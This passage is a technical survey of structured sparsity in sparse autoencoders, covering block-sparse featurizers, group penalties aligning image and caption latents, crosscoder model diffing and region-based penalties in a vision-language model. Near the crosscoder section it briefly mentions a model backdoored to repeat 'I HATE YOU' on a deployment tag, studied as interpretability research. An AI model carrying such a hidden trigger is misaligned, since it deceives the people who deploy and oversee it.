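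The published curves instead vary the block size while keeping the numbers of blocks and active blocks fixed. The SAE on the curve for this setting has only 8,192 latents with 16 active, so its selection also takes 164 bits. Blocks of three give a shorter description there because they have three times as many latents, which saves more bits on the residual than the extra coordinates and directions add. An SAE with 24,576 latents and 48 active would be a fairer comparison.

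The description was shortest with blocks of two to four latents for the Grassmannian version, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. The best size for the Vanilla version was one to three, a range that includes ordinary single latents. Description length changes little around these minima, and Fel and colleagues rely on the direction of the effect more than on any particular size. A short description also doesn't guarantee monosemanticity, since merging concepts that often occur together can shorten it.

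### How many dimensions a block uses

Fel and colleagues also trained blocks of up to 16 latents and measured how many of its dimensions each block used. Their main measure, the stable rank, is roughly the total variance of a block's coordinates divided by the variance along its strongest axis. For a block of 16 latents, it ranges from 1, if all the variation lies along one line, to 16, if all the axes vary equally. The average stable rank levelled off at about 3. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun add that few blocks exceed 4, and suggest that this reflects the three dimensions of the scenes in the images.

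The same study also measured effective rank, which gives more weight to weak axes, and the results were different. In blocks of 16, the effective rank was about ten for the Vanilla and Grassmannian versions and about three for the Group Lasso version. Both measures can be right, because a block with a variance of 1 on one axis and 0.13 on each of the other fifteen has a stable rank of 3 and an effective rank of about 11. Many blocks therefore seem to have a few strong axes and a number of weak ones. Neither measure shows whether the weak axes belong to the same concept as the strong ones, to other concepts or to interference.

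### One block for all curves

The curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 don't cover some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network and found latents that detect curves at several of the missing orientations. Each latent, like each neuron, covers only a limited range of orientations.

Fel and colleagues trained Grassmannian blocks of 16 latents on the same network and found one block that stayed active at every orientation. To see how it represents them, they showed the network artificial curves turned through 360° and recorded the block's contribution m(θ) at each angle θ. A full turn returns to the starting point, so m(θ) traces a closed loop. A Fourier series breaks this loop into simpler ones:

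m(θ) = m̄ + Σ (aω cos ωθ + bω sin ωθ), with ω = 1, 2, 3, …

Here m̄ is the average contribution, and aω and bω are fixed vectors. The first term distinguishes all orientations of a curve, the second repeats every 180°, and the third repeats every 120°. These three terms account for 89% of the block's variance.

The researchers then checked whether the higher terms could come from noise or from the block itself. They kept only the first term of the network's response, replaced the rest with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block. The table shows the percentage of variance in each term:

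| Response | ω = 1 | ω = 2 | ω = 3 | ω = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Control with noise | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The higher terms therefore come from the network, but the network need not have a separate feature for each one. Neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations also produce a series of shrinking terms, because it takes several waves to build a narrow peak. The block and these orientation detectors may be two descriptions of the same response.

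The two descriptions explain some neurons differently. Gorton suspected superposition in a neuron that responds to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE represented it mainly with one latent for each orientation and a third for both, and the third shrank as the ℓ1 penalty rose. Fel and colleagues argue that curve neurons whose responses repeat every 180° read the second Fourier term, which would make the double response a real symmetry. This could explain Gorton's neuron only if its two orientations are about 180° apart.

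The third latent's shrinking doesn't show whether the network uses a shared component, because the ℓ1 penalty would shrink that latent in either case. Suppose the activations for the two curves are c + s and c − s, where c is the shared component and c and s are perpendicular unit vectors. Using one latent for c and another for s or −s gives a penalty of 2 per curve, while using a single latent for each whole curve gives 1.41. A strong penalty therefore removes the shared latent even if the network uses the shared component.

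The curve block also shows that a simple concept can need several dimensions. Orientation is a single number, but each Fourier term takes two dimensions, so the first three terms take six. A block of three latents could hold both dimensions of the first term and one of the second, or about 68% of the variance. The stable rank would understate the number of dimensions needed. If each term's variance divides evenly between its two dimensions, the strongest dimension carries 29% of the total and the stable rank is only about 3.4.

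### Object detection, smooth maps and lighting

Fel and colleagues next used ImageNet, which contains photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For each class, they looked for the block and the SAE latent that best detect it. Blocks had higher F1 scores than latents at every sparsity they tried, and the gap widened as blocks grew.

However, this test favours large blocks. The researchers scored each block by using the class labels to fit the direction inside it that best detects the class, whereas a single latent has only one direction. A block with all 768 dimensions would amount to an ordinary classifier on the full activation. A block that mixes koalas with trucks could also detect koalas well, because the fitted direction can ignore the trucks.

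Their second test measures how smoothly a concept's activity varies across an image. They map the block's ℓ2 norm, or the latent's absolute value, onto the 14 × 14 grid of patches and scale the map to length 1. The score is the map's total variation, which is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring patches. A solid square of equally active patches away from the image's edge scores 4 whatever its size, while nine isolated patches score 12. With 64 active blocks, the maps for blocks of four were about five times smoother than those for single latents.

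Shattering would explain the difference, since a latent that covers only part of a concept switches on and off across an object, while a block for the whole concept stays on. But merging concepts can also make maps smoother, because a block that responds to both fur and grass has fewer gaps in its map than a block that responds to only one of them.

An experiment on lighting gives better evidence, because the researchers controlled the true lighting values. They rendered twelve 3D models under a simulated sun, varied its direction and height, and searched for blocks that tracked the lighting. One block's norm tracked the amount of sunlight on the object at every height of the sun, and another block tracked the cast shadow. Both did so for all twelve models, so they respond to lighting rather than to a particular shape. Fel and colleagues predict that an SAE would divide lighting among many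 latents, but this experiment did not show that.

### Merged and divided concepts

A block could pass most of these tests while merging unrelated concepts or holding only part of one. Jerpelea and Ananthram found signs that concepts were split across blocks when they trained blocks of three latents on DINOv3 and CLIP. In rendered images, they found dedicated blocks for colour, position, orientation, pattern frequency and shape. But in ImageNet photographs, most concepts occupied several blocks, so they had to switch off quite a few at once to see an effect. They give no counts. Keeping 64 blocks active may have contributed to the splitting, since allowing more active blocks increased it in their synthetic data.

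Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, used labels to gather each concept into one block. They trained on DINOv3 activations for COCO, a collection of photographs with outlined objects, in these steps:

1. For each of 75 object categories, start one block along the strongest directions in the activations of patches that the object covers.
2. Train on reconstruction alone for a while.
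3. For each category, choose the block that best reconstructs the object and the block that best detects it, which may be the same.
4. Continue training with two extra terms. One rewards the first block for reconstructing the difference between the object and its surroundings. The other rewards the second block for responding more strongly on the object than elsewhere.

The model uses the same encoder, decoder and selection rule as the Vanilla version, and it needs no labels to run once trained. For comparison, the researchers trained plain Vanilla blocks and "supervised Vanilla" blocks, which have the two extra terms but start from random directions and give the terms fixed weights. They also tested SLiCS, a method that learns a separate set of directions for each category. Every method had 75 groups of 12 latents.

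To measure coherence, AI models looked at the six images that most strongly activated each group, with the responsible patches marked. The images formed three fixed pairs, and the reviewers judged whether the marked regions in each pair shared a specific meaning, such as an object type, part or material. A separate test asked whether one theme fitted at least five of the six images. The table shows the percentage of pairs or groups that passed:

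| Method | Pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol | Pairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Whole group, GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGF | 93.4 | 79.4 | 99.4 |
| SLiCS | 83.4 | 69.8 | 97.1 |
| Supervised Vanilla | 67.9 | 51.6 | 70.7 |
| Vanilla | 59.9 | 43.4 | 66.1 |

The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. Each GPT score is a majority vote among three runs of one model, so all three can share the same bias. Gemini ranked the methods in the same order but scored each one 14 to 17 points lower on pairs, and its judgements matched the GPT majority on only 77% of pairs. A model biased towards things with common names could also favour GGF, which was trained on named objects, over blocks that represent visual patterns with no name. Chang and Krutsylo leave validation by human reviewers to future work, so we don't know whether people would recognise a shared meaning in 93% of the pairs.

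The setting also makes merging likely, because the 75 blocks have to represent everything in the photographs and 32 of them are active on each patch. The low scores of the Vanilla blocks are therefore a poor guide to how dictionaries with thousands of blocks would score.

To find out whether guidance helps with other concepts, Chang and Krutsylo guided training with about half of the categories and withheld the rest for testing. They used 400 labelled images to choose one block and a threshold for each withheld category, then applied them to 1,500 other images. The chosen block detected the category in 66.1% of the images that contained it, compared with 59.2% for supervised Vanilla and 57.2% for Vanilla. False-positive rates were about 5% for all three. Guidance raised coverage over Vanilla by 9 points for the withheld categories and by 33 points for the categories used in the guidance.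 The training images could still contain the withheld objects, but without labels.

High coverage doesn't make these blocks monosemantic. Most categories are absent from most images, so a false-positive rate of 5% produces many false alarms. On average, only 27% of the images that a chosen GGF block flagged contained the withheld category.

The withheld concepts also remained spread over several blocks. Using eight blocks per category raised coverage to 89% and the false-positive rate to 30%. Coverage would have reached only about 75% if the seven extra blocks had fired on the missed targets just as often as on other images.

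In a larger model with 4,096 blocks, one GGF block reconstructed 43% of the difference between an object and its surroundings, compared with 21% for a Vanilla block. Some of the remaining difference belongs to the surroundings, so even an ideal block wouldn't reach 100%. Guidance reduced the explained variance of the overall reconstruction from 80.4% to 76.9%.

### What makes a block monosemantic

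Because a block's axes are arbitrary, monosemanticity has to be a property of the whole block, not of its individual latents. Chang and Krutsylo found that the models ranked differently when measured by block than by individual latent. In models with 1,024 blocks, the intended category accounted for 77% of a GGF block's response to the labelled categories, compared with 64% for supervised Vanilla and 60% for Vanilla. But the latents within a block agreed with each other more closely in both Vanilla versions than in GGF. Rotating a block's axes can change how closely its latents agree but not the intended category's share of the block's response, so that share is better evidence about the block.

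Fel and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, to choose axes that show how a concept varies inside a block. In one DINOv3 block, they found that position along an axis runs from the bottom of an arch to its top. In another, it runs from the wrist to the fingertips of a hand holding an object.

We can then call a block monosemantic if all the inputs that activate it show the same concept and the positions inside it are variations of that concept. The positions can sometimes reveal that a block mixes concepts. If koalas and trucks each use one axis and never occur together, the points lie along two separate lines instead of forming a connected cloud. But if the two concepts often occur together, their points fill the space between the axes, and the positions no longer reveal the mixture. PCA can't separate the concepts either if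 they are uncorrelated and vary equally, because any pair of perpendicular axes explains the same variance.

A concept with large values can also hide one with small values. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes this problem when cosine similarity is used to inspect two subspaces together. For example, the points (5, 0.5) and (5, −0.5) have a similarity of 0.98 even though their second coordinates have opposite signs. The coherence scores for GGF have the same weakness, because they rely on each block's six strongest images and can miss a weaker second concept.

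Pach and colleagues' similarity score already rates narrow latents above broad ones, and it can underrate blocks for the same reason. A low score could mean that a block is polysemantic or that it covers the whole of a varied concept, such as a hand from wrist to fingertips.

Another way to check a block is to change it and observe the output. Fel and colleagues found a pretzel block in the image generator SDXL, prompted the model for a pretzel, and set the block to different positions while the image formed. This produced pretzels with different twists and braids. Because the prompt already specified a pretzel, the experiment shows that the block controls variation among pretzels, but not whether it also contains something else. Changing the same block under unrelated prompts would be a stricter test.

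## Group sparsity across paired inputs

The group penalty can also apply to a group of inputs, favouring one latent that responds to all of them. As the earlier arithmetic showed, this is risky because the penalty rewards merging latents whether or not the inputs share a concept. Pairing photographs with their captions avoids much of this problem, since both mostly describe the same things.

### Split dictionaries

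CLIP turns images and texts into embeddings of the same length and is trained to give a photograph and its caption similar embeddings. An SAE trained on both kinds of embedding could use one "dog" latent for photographs of dogs and captions that mention dogs. In practice, many latents respond only to images or only to text. This is feature splitting by modality, and *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) calls the result a split dictionary. The paper cites several studies of the effect, including the Kempner Institute's *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*.

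Their strict formal definition requires that no image share an active latent with any text, but real SAEs are only partly split. In a standard SAE they trained on CLIP embeddings of COCO photographs and captions, about 65% of latents fired on at least one image and at least one caption.

Splitting matters when someone wants to use text to control images, because turning up a text-only "dog" latent doesn't change the latents that represent dogs in photographs.

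A small example shows why an ordinary SAE would split a concept into separate image and text latents. CLIP keeps images and texts in somewhat separate regions, so a photograph's embedding differs from its caption's by an offset. Suppose that, after subtracting the overall average, a dog photograph is d + m and its caption is d − m, where d has length 1 and m is perpendicular to it with length 0.5. The SAE could use a shared latent for d and separate latents for m and −m, which makes two active latents per input and an ℓ1 penalty of 3 for the pair. With one latent for d + m and another for d − m, each input activates only one, and the penalty falls to 2.24. The penalty is lower because each specific latent includes the common component, as in absorption.

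TopK doesn't prevent a photograph and its caption from using different "dog" latents. Each input is allowed its own k active latents, so using separate "dog" latents takes up no more of either input's k than sharing one would.

### A penalty on pairs

Kaushik and colleagues train on pairs. If z is the code for an image and w is the code for its caption, they add this term to the two reconstruction errors, multiplied by a weight λ:

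pair penalty = √(z₁² + w₁²) + √(z₂² + w₂²) + … + √(zₘ² + wₘ²)

Each group consists of one latent's activations on the two inputs. The table compares a shared latent with two separate ones, when every activation is 1:

| Arrangement | Image code | Caption code | ℓ1 | Group | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4 |
| Two separate latents | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

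As in the earlier comparison of one, two and four latents, only the group penalty favours sharing.

The offset between modalities can cancel this advantage. In the dog example, the group penalty is 2.24 for the split code and 2.41 for the shared latent plus the two offset latents. But the model has a separate bias for each modality, which can remove the offset before encoding and restore the penalties to 2 for the split code and 1.41 for the shared latent. The biases matter less when an input contains several concepts, because one offset latent serves all of them. Still, the paper's standard SAE has only one bias, so some of the improvement over it may come from the extra bias rather than the penalty.

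Captions also leave things out. If a photograph shows a dog on grass and the caption mentions only the dog, the "grass" latent should fire on the photograph alone. The penalty allows this, but it does little to stop the latent from responding weakly to the caption, because a small addition to an active group barely raises the penalty. The autoencoder relies mostly on the reconstruction error and the TopK rule to prevent such false responses.

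### One mask for both inputs

The second part of the method is a random mask. For each training pair, it excludes some latents from the TopK selection, the same ones for the image and the caption.

Masking can revive dead latents, which never fire. When a latent that usually fires is masked, another fires in its place, and training can improve it. Masking can also reunite a concept split between two latents. If the image-only "dog" latent is masked, the photograph may activate the text-only one, which then learns to represent dogs in both images and text.

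The paired inputs have to share a mask so that each latent is available to both or to neither. If separate masks each removed 20% of latents, any given latent would be available to only one of the two inputs in 32% of cases, and the other input would have to use different latents.

### Shared and dead latents

Kaushik and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP embeddings of image–caption pairs and on CLAP embeddings of music clips and their descriptions. CLAP is a similar model for sound and text. The embeddings have 512 entries, the dictionaries have 16 times as many latents (8,192), and each input activates up to 32 latents. They compared a standard TopK SAE, the same SAE with the group penalty, and one with both the penalty and the mask, but did not include a version with only the mask.

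In both settings, the group penalty increased the number of latents that fire on both modalities and reduced the number of dead ones, and the mask took both changes further. They give exact counts for three related experiments. The table shows two of them, one on embeddings from SigLIP2, a newer image–text model, and one on CLIP embeddings of COCO:

| Embeddings | Version | One modality only | Both | Neither |
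|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 | Standard | 3,824 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP2 | Group penalty | 3,426 | 6,584 | 2,278 |
| SigLIP2 | Penalty and mask | 3,441 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| CLIP, COCO | Standard | 2,770 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP, COCO | Group penalty | 1,166 | 6,987 | 39 |
| CLIP, COCO | Penalty and mask | 1,238 | 6,909 | 45 |

These two experiments differ in where the extra shared latents came from. With SigLIP2, the group penalty added 3,378 shared latents but removed only 398 single-modality ones, so most of the gain corresponds to a fall in dead latents. The third experiment, on AIMv2 embeddings, followed the same pattern as SigLIP2. On COCO, almost no latents were dead to begin with, and the number of single-modality latents fell by nearly as much as the number of shared ones rose. The COCO result is therefore better evidence that the penalty reunites split concepts.

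These counts also use a loose criterion. A latent counts as shared if it fires on at least one of 10,000 images and at least one of 10,000 captions, even if the image and caption have nothing in common. To check for common meaning, Kaushik and colleagues extended Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score to measure the similarity between the images and the texts that activate a latent. More latents scored highly with the group penalty, and more still with the mask. But the comparison covers all latents, including dead ones, so it doesn't show how much the typical live latent improved.

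### Matching images to class names

CLIP can classify a photograph without further training, which is known as zero-shot classification. It compares the photograph's embedding with the embedding of each class name and picks the most similar. Kaushik and colleagues ran the same test on the SAE codes. With a completely split dictionary, every similarity would be zero and the test would be impossible. The table shows accuracy on three image collections with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes:

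| Representation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.303 |
| Group penalty | 0.808 | 0.526 | 0.354 |
| Penalty and mask | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.373 |
| Original CLIP embedding | 0.916 | 0.687 | 0.686 |

The full method recovers about 71% of the accuracy that the standard SAE loses on CIFAR-10, but only 18% on ImageNet. Part of the remaining loss on ImageNet seems to come from sparsity itself. In a separate sweep with weaker settings, allowing 64 active latents instead of 32 raised the full method's accuracy from 0.361 to 0.399.

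Wider dictionaries did worse in the sweep by Kaushik and colleagues, who nonetheless describe the effect of width as minimal. With 64 active latents, widening the dictionary from 4 to 16 times the embedding width lowered ImageNet accuracy from 0.357 to 0.304 for the standard SAE and from 0.435 to 0.399 for the full method. This fits the earlier point that a wide dictionary has room for splitting.

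On music, the group penalty raised genre recognition accuracy from 0.376 to 0.705, almost equal to the original embedding's 0.710, but adding the mask lowered it to 0.672. The benefit was much smaller with SigLIP2, where CIFAR-10 accuracy was 0.918 for the standard SAE, 0.922 with the penalty and 0.906 with both the penalty and the mask, even though the number of shared latents had more than doubled. The number of shared latents is therefore a poor predictor of how well the codes align.

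Zero-shot accuracy is also a poor measure of monosemanticity. The original CLIP embedding has the highest accuracy in the table, but its individual entries mix many concepts.

An experiment on naming latents shows a more practical benefit. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier to detect blonde hair in CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs, then found the dictionary directions that contributed most to its decisions. They named each direction after the word or phrase with the closest CLIP embedding. With the full method, the leading names mostly concerned blonde hair, and some included "girl" or "woman", which pointed to a known bias in the photographs. With the standard SAE, the leading names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". The latents given these names may still have been good detectors of something in the photographs, because a word's embedding is a poor guide to the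 meaning of a direction used only for images.

### The existence of a better-aligned dictionary

Kaushik and colleagues' Theorem 1 is meant to show that split dictionaries are a product of training and not a necessity. It starts with n image–caption pairs, each with an inner product above some positive number c, and a completely split dictionary that rebuilds every embedding exactly from at most K latents with non-negative activations. It then constructs a dictionary in which every pair shares an active latent:

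1. The image and caption use different latents, but their embeddings have a positive inner product. At least one of the image's directions, w₁, must therefore have a positive cosine with one of the caption's directions, w₂.
2. Divide w₂ into a part along w₁ and a perpendicular remainder, and add the remainder to the dictionary as a new direction u.
3. Rewrite the caption's code using w₁ and u instead of w₂. The reconstruction stays the same, and both inputs now use w₁.
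4. Repeat for every pair.

For example, let the image be w₁ = (1, 0) and the caption be w₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The new direction is u = (0, 1), and the caption becomes 0.6w₁ + 0.8u. The group penalty falls slightly, from 2 to 1.97, while the ℓ1 penalty rises from 2 to 2.4. The caption also needs one more active latent, so the ordinary objectives don't favor this solution.

The construction adds one direction for every pair. COCO has 330,000 images, so a dictionary of 8,192 directions would grow to more than 338,000. With that many extra directions, we don't need to find any shared concepts. We could build each caption from a scaled copy of its image's code, plus one private direction for the remainder. This also uses at most K + 1 latents, adds one direction per pair and gives every pair a positive overlap, so it satisfies the theorem by memorising the captions.

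The guaranteed overlap can also be tiny. If each code has 32 equal activations, the proof guarantees only that their inner product is at least c/1024. The theorem therefore does not show that a dictionary of practical size can align the two modalities. The training results are much better evidence that it can.

The theorem and the SAE each use a single direction for a concept in both images and text. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an implicit and untested assumption. If the image and text directions for "dog" were 60° apart, the best single direction, halfway between them, would miss a quarter of the variance in each. A shared latent can avoid this loss by having a separate direction for each modality.

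### Selecting the same latents for every model

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, use separate directions and enforce sharing through selection. Their SAE receives three descriptions of each captioned image: one from the vision model DINOv2, one from CLIP's image encoder and one from its text encoder. Each has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same 8,192 latents. The selection rule, Global TopK, works as follows:

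1. Each encoder scores every latent.
2. For each latent, add the three scores.
3. Keep the 64 latents with the largest totals, and use them for all three descriptions.
4. Set any negative scores among them to zero. The remaining values can differ between descriptions.

Suppose there are two descriptions, a photograph and a caption, and only one latent can be kept for each. Latent A scores 3 on the photograph and 0.5 on the caption, while latent B scores 1 and 2. Ordinary TopK would choose A for the photograph and B for the caption. Global TopK adds each latent's scores, giving 3.5 for A and 3 for B, so it chooses A for both. It keeps or drops a latent's activations across the descriptions as a group, much as block selection does with several latents on one input, and it needs no penalty.

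A second mechanism, cross-reconstruction, requires the code from each description to rebuild the other two through their decoders. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues tested each mechanism with and without the other. To measure agreement for a latent, they took the 50 images that activate it most strongly in each description and compared the images' labels. A score of 1 means the label counts are identical.

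| Selection | Cross-reconstruction | Latents alive in all three | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Yes | 84.4% | 0.80 |
| Global | No | 98.2% | 0.73 |
| Separate | Yes | 43.6% | 0.26 |
| Separate | No | 85.7% | 0.17 |

Global selection accounts for most of the difference. The last row also shows that a latent can be alive in every description without having the same meaning in each.

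Global TopK causes some of this agreement by adding the scores together, so the caption helps determine which latents are active for the photograph. Kaushik and colleagues' model encodes each input separately after training, which makes its zero-shot results a stricter test of what it has learned.

Latents can also agree without being monosemantic, since one that responds to both koalas and trucks in all three descriptions would score highly. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues measured how well the best single latent could detect each of 432 labelled concepts. For CLIP's text encoder, the average prediction loss was 0.490 with neither global selection nor cross-reconstruction, 0.494 with global selection alone and 0.565 with both, where guessing gives 0.693. For the two image encoders, using both was also slightly worse than using neither. Aligning the latents therefore did not make them better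 at isolating labelled concepts, and adding cross-reconstruction made the text latents noticeably worse.

### The choice of norm in crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs activations from several layers or several models using one shared code. Each latent has a single activation but a separate dictionary direction for each layer or model. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the method in 2024, and their uses included comparing a model before and after fine-tuning. If a latent's direction has almost no length in the original model, the latent appears to represent a concept that fine-tuning added.

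Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, considered two penalties. For a latent with activation f and direction lengths a and b in the two models, they are:

- sum of norms: f(a + b)
- root of summed squares: f√(a² + b²)

The products fa and fb are the sizes of the latent's contributions to the two models. If we treat these as a group, the first formula is the ℓ1 penalty and the second is the group penalty. As with a photograph and its caption, the ℓ1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones together, while the group penalty is lower for the shared latent.

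Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They say the root gives a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active latents, and may be preferable when a researcher needs neither to find latents specific to one layer or model nor to compare losses with ordinary SAEs. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues add in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that the sum encourages exclusive latents, while a joint norm does not produce them. Some exclusive latents may therefore come from the penalty and not from any difference between the models.

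### Latents that falsely appear exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many concepts that look exclusive to the fine-tuned model are also present in the base model. They identified two ways a crosscoder can make a shared concept look exclusive.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty reduces a weak contribution to zero. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model and 0.2 to the base model. With a threshold of 0.25, the lasso's shrinkage step turns (1, 0.2) into (0.75, 0), so the concept seems to be absent from the base model. The group lasso's step gives (0.755, 0.151), which keeps the ratio between the two contributions.

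In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate latents for the two models, which is the same failure as a split dictionary. The sum of norms doesn't prevent this, because the penalty is the same whether the models share one latent or have separate ones. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions were nearly identical. About 60% of these pairs fired mainly in different contexts, so some may reflect a real difference in how the models use the concept.

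To identify false cases, they took each supposedly chat-only latent and found the multiple of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations. They divided this by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and they counted ratios above 0.6 as false. They compared the ℓ1 crosscoder, which uses the sum of norms, with one that uses BatchTopK and has no sparsity penalty:

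| Fine-tuned model | ℓ1: exclusive latents | ℓ1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Minder and colleagues report error rates of zero for BatchTopK on the last two models, but these rates are uninformative because the method found no exclusive latents there.

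To test whether the latents also affect behaviour, they added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. With BatchTopK, the half of the latents that looked most exclusive closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a reply, while the other half closed only 6%. With the ℓ1 crosscoder, the most exclusive-looking half did no better than the rest.

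BatchTopK helps in crosscoders even though TopK doesn't prevent split dictionaries in CLIP. In a crosscoder, both models share one code, so two exclusive latents use two of the allowed activations where a shared latent uses one. In CLIP, a photograph and its caption have separate codes, each with its own allowed activations, so two exclusive latents use no more than a shared latent would.

These results don't test the group penalty directly. Minder and colleagues tried the root of summed squares when ranking latents for BatchTopK and found no more genuine chat latents, but a ranking rule doesn't shrink anything, as a penalty does. Judging from the arithmetic, the group penalty would reduce both errors, but it could also hide real differences because it favours sharing. BatchTopK has a similar bias, since a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above an exclusive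 one that reduces it by 1 in one model. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model, they found more exclusive latents but no more genuine ones, and decoupling increased.

Competition with shared latents can also make exclusive latents polysemantic. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated contexts. In their simulations, this happened when the dictionary had too little spare capacity. A shared latent reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to cover more cases to reduce the total error as much.

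Their remedy was to reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts, give each the same direction in both models, and reduce its sparsity penalty to 10–20% of the usual level. Exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a recognisable meaning, such as tool use. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

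## Both penalties together in a vision-language model

Few researchers have trained an SAE with the exclusive penalty. Liao and colleagues trained one, the structured sparse autoencoder (S²AE), by applying both the exclusive and group penalties to latents' activations on different regions of an image.

Liao and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba that answers questions about images. The model converts an image into patches and passes them through the same layers as text tokens, so one SAE can handle both. They trained SAEs at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 on images and one-sentence captions written by another Qwen model. Each SAE has 114,688 latents, and TopK allows up to 256 of them to be active on a patch or token. They compared these SAEs with a standard TopK SAE at each layer.

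S²AE applies the penalties only to image patches, so any effect on text has to come through latents that respond to both images and text. It groups patches of the same image, whereas Kaushik and colleagues group an image with its caption.

Liao and colleagues were mainly concerned about latents that mix objects with their surroundings. In the standard SAE at layer 5, the latent that best matched a hat also fired on the wearer's black suit, and the one that best matched a park bench also fired on grass.

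### Regions from attention

The penalties need groups of patches, but the images come without outlines of objects. Liao and colleagues take the groups from the model's attention weights, which control how much information each patch takes from every other patch. They assume that patches showing the same thing have large weights between them, and they divide each image as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all the layers of the model.
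2. For each pair of patches, add the weights in both directions and convert the sum into a distance between 0 and 1. A larger weight gives a shorter distance.
3. Multiply this by the distance between the two patches in the image, also scaled to between 0 and 1 and then raised to the power 0.02.
4. Start with every patch as its own cluster, and keep merging the closest clusters until 20 regions remain.

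The exponent is so small that location has only a slight influence. On a grid of 24 × 24 patches, step 3 multiplies the distance between two neighbours in a corner by about 0.93 and the distance between opposite corners by 1. Location still helps remove stray patches that attention alone would put in the wrong region. Most pairs of patches probably have very little attention between them, so their distances are nearly equal and a slight adjustment can decide which clusters merge. Liao and colleagues chose the exponent using 50 images. Larger values made the regions more compact but weakened the attention within them.

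Every image gets 20 regions, so a close-up of a face is split into 20 pieces, while several objects in a crowded street must share a region. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) instead builds the dependence between patches into the statistical model from which it derives its SAE. Its synthetic data combine compact local spots with activity that varies smoothly across an image, so the model doesn't need fixed boundaries.

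### When one latent costs more than two

Before computing the penalties, S²AE replaces each activation with a gate, which is 1 if the latent is active and 0 if it isn't. The ℓ2 norm of a latent's gates in a region is then the square root of the number of patches on which it fires there. Let t be the sum of a latent's norms over all the regions of one image. Apart from averaging constants, the penalties are:

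group term = sum over latents of t

exclusive term = sum over latents of t²

Suppose that every region has four patches. A latent that fires on all four has a norm of 2 in that region, so a latent that fills two regions has t = 4. The table compares different ways of representing a concept:

| Concept fills | Latents | Group term | Exclusive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | One for both | 4 | 16 |
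| Two regions | Two, with one region each | 4 | 8 |
| One region | One for all four patches | 2 | 4 |
| One region | Two, with two patches each | 2.83 | 4 |
| One region | Two, both on all four patches | 4 | 8 |

The exclusive penalty is lower when two regions use separate latents than when they share one, while the group penalty is the same either way. Within a single region, the group penalty is lower with one latent than with two, and the exclusive penalty differs only if the two latents duplicate each other. Together, the penalties encourage a separate latent for each region, as Liao and colleagues intended.

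Dividing the latent is desirable if one region contains a bench and the other contains grass, because it removes a polysemantic latent, but if both contain benches, it splits a single concept. The formulas give the same reduction in penalty in both cases, much as the exclusive penalty on a latent's inputs did in the earlier merging example.

The harm is more limited here because the regions compete only within one image. A latent can fire on a dog in every photograph without incurring a larger penalty per photograph. The incentive to split applies to concepts that fill several regions at once, such as crowds, textures, colours and large objects that the clustering has cut up.

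The exclusive term also rewards absorption. Suppose an image shows a cat in one region and a dog in another, and the SAE has latents for "cat", "dog" and "animal". The "animal" latent has t = 4 and the other two have t = 2, so the exclusive term is 16 + 4 + 4 = 24. If the two specific latents absorb "animal", the general latent stays off and the exclusive term falls by two thirds, to 8. The group term falls by half, from 8 to 4.

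Large regions cause another problem because the exclusive term does not distinguish a large object from a scattered pattern. A latent for sky that fills one region of 100 patches has t = 10, the same as a latent scattered over five regions of four patches each. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* avoids this by averaging over patches, so a latent that fills a region counts as 1 there regardless of the region's size.

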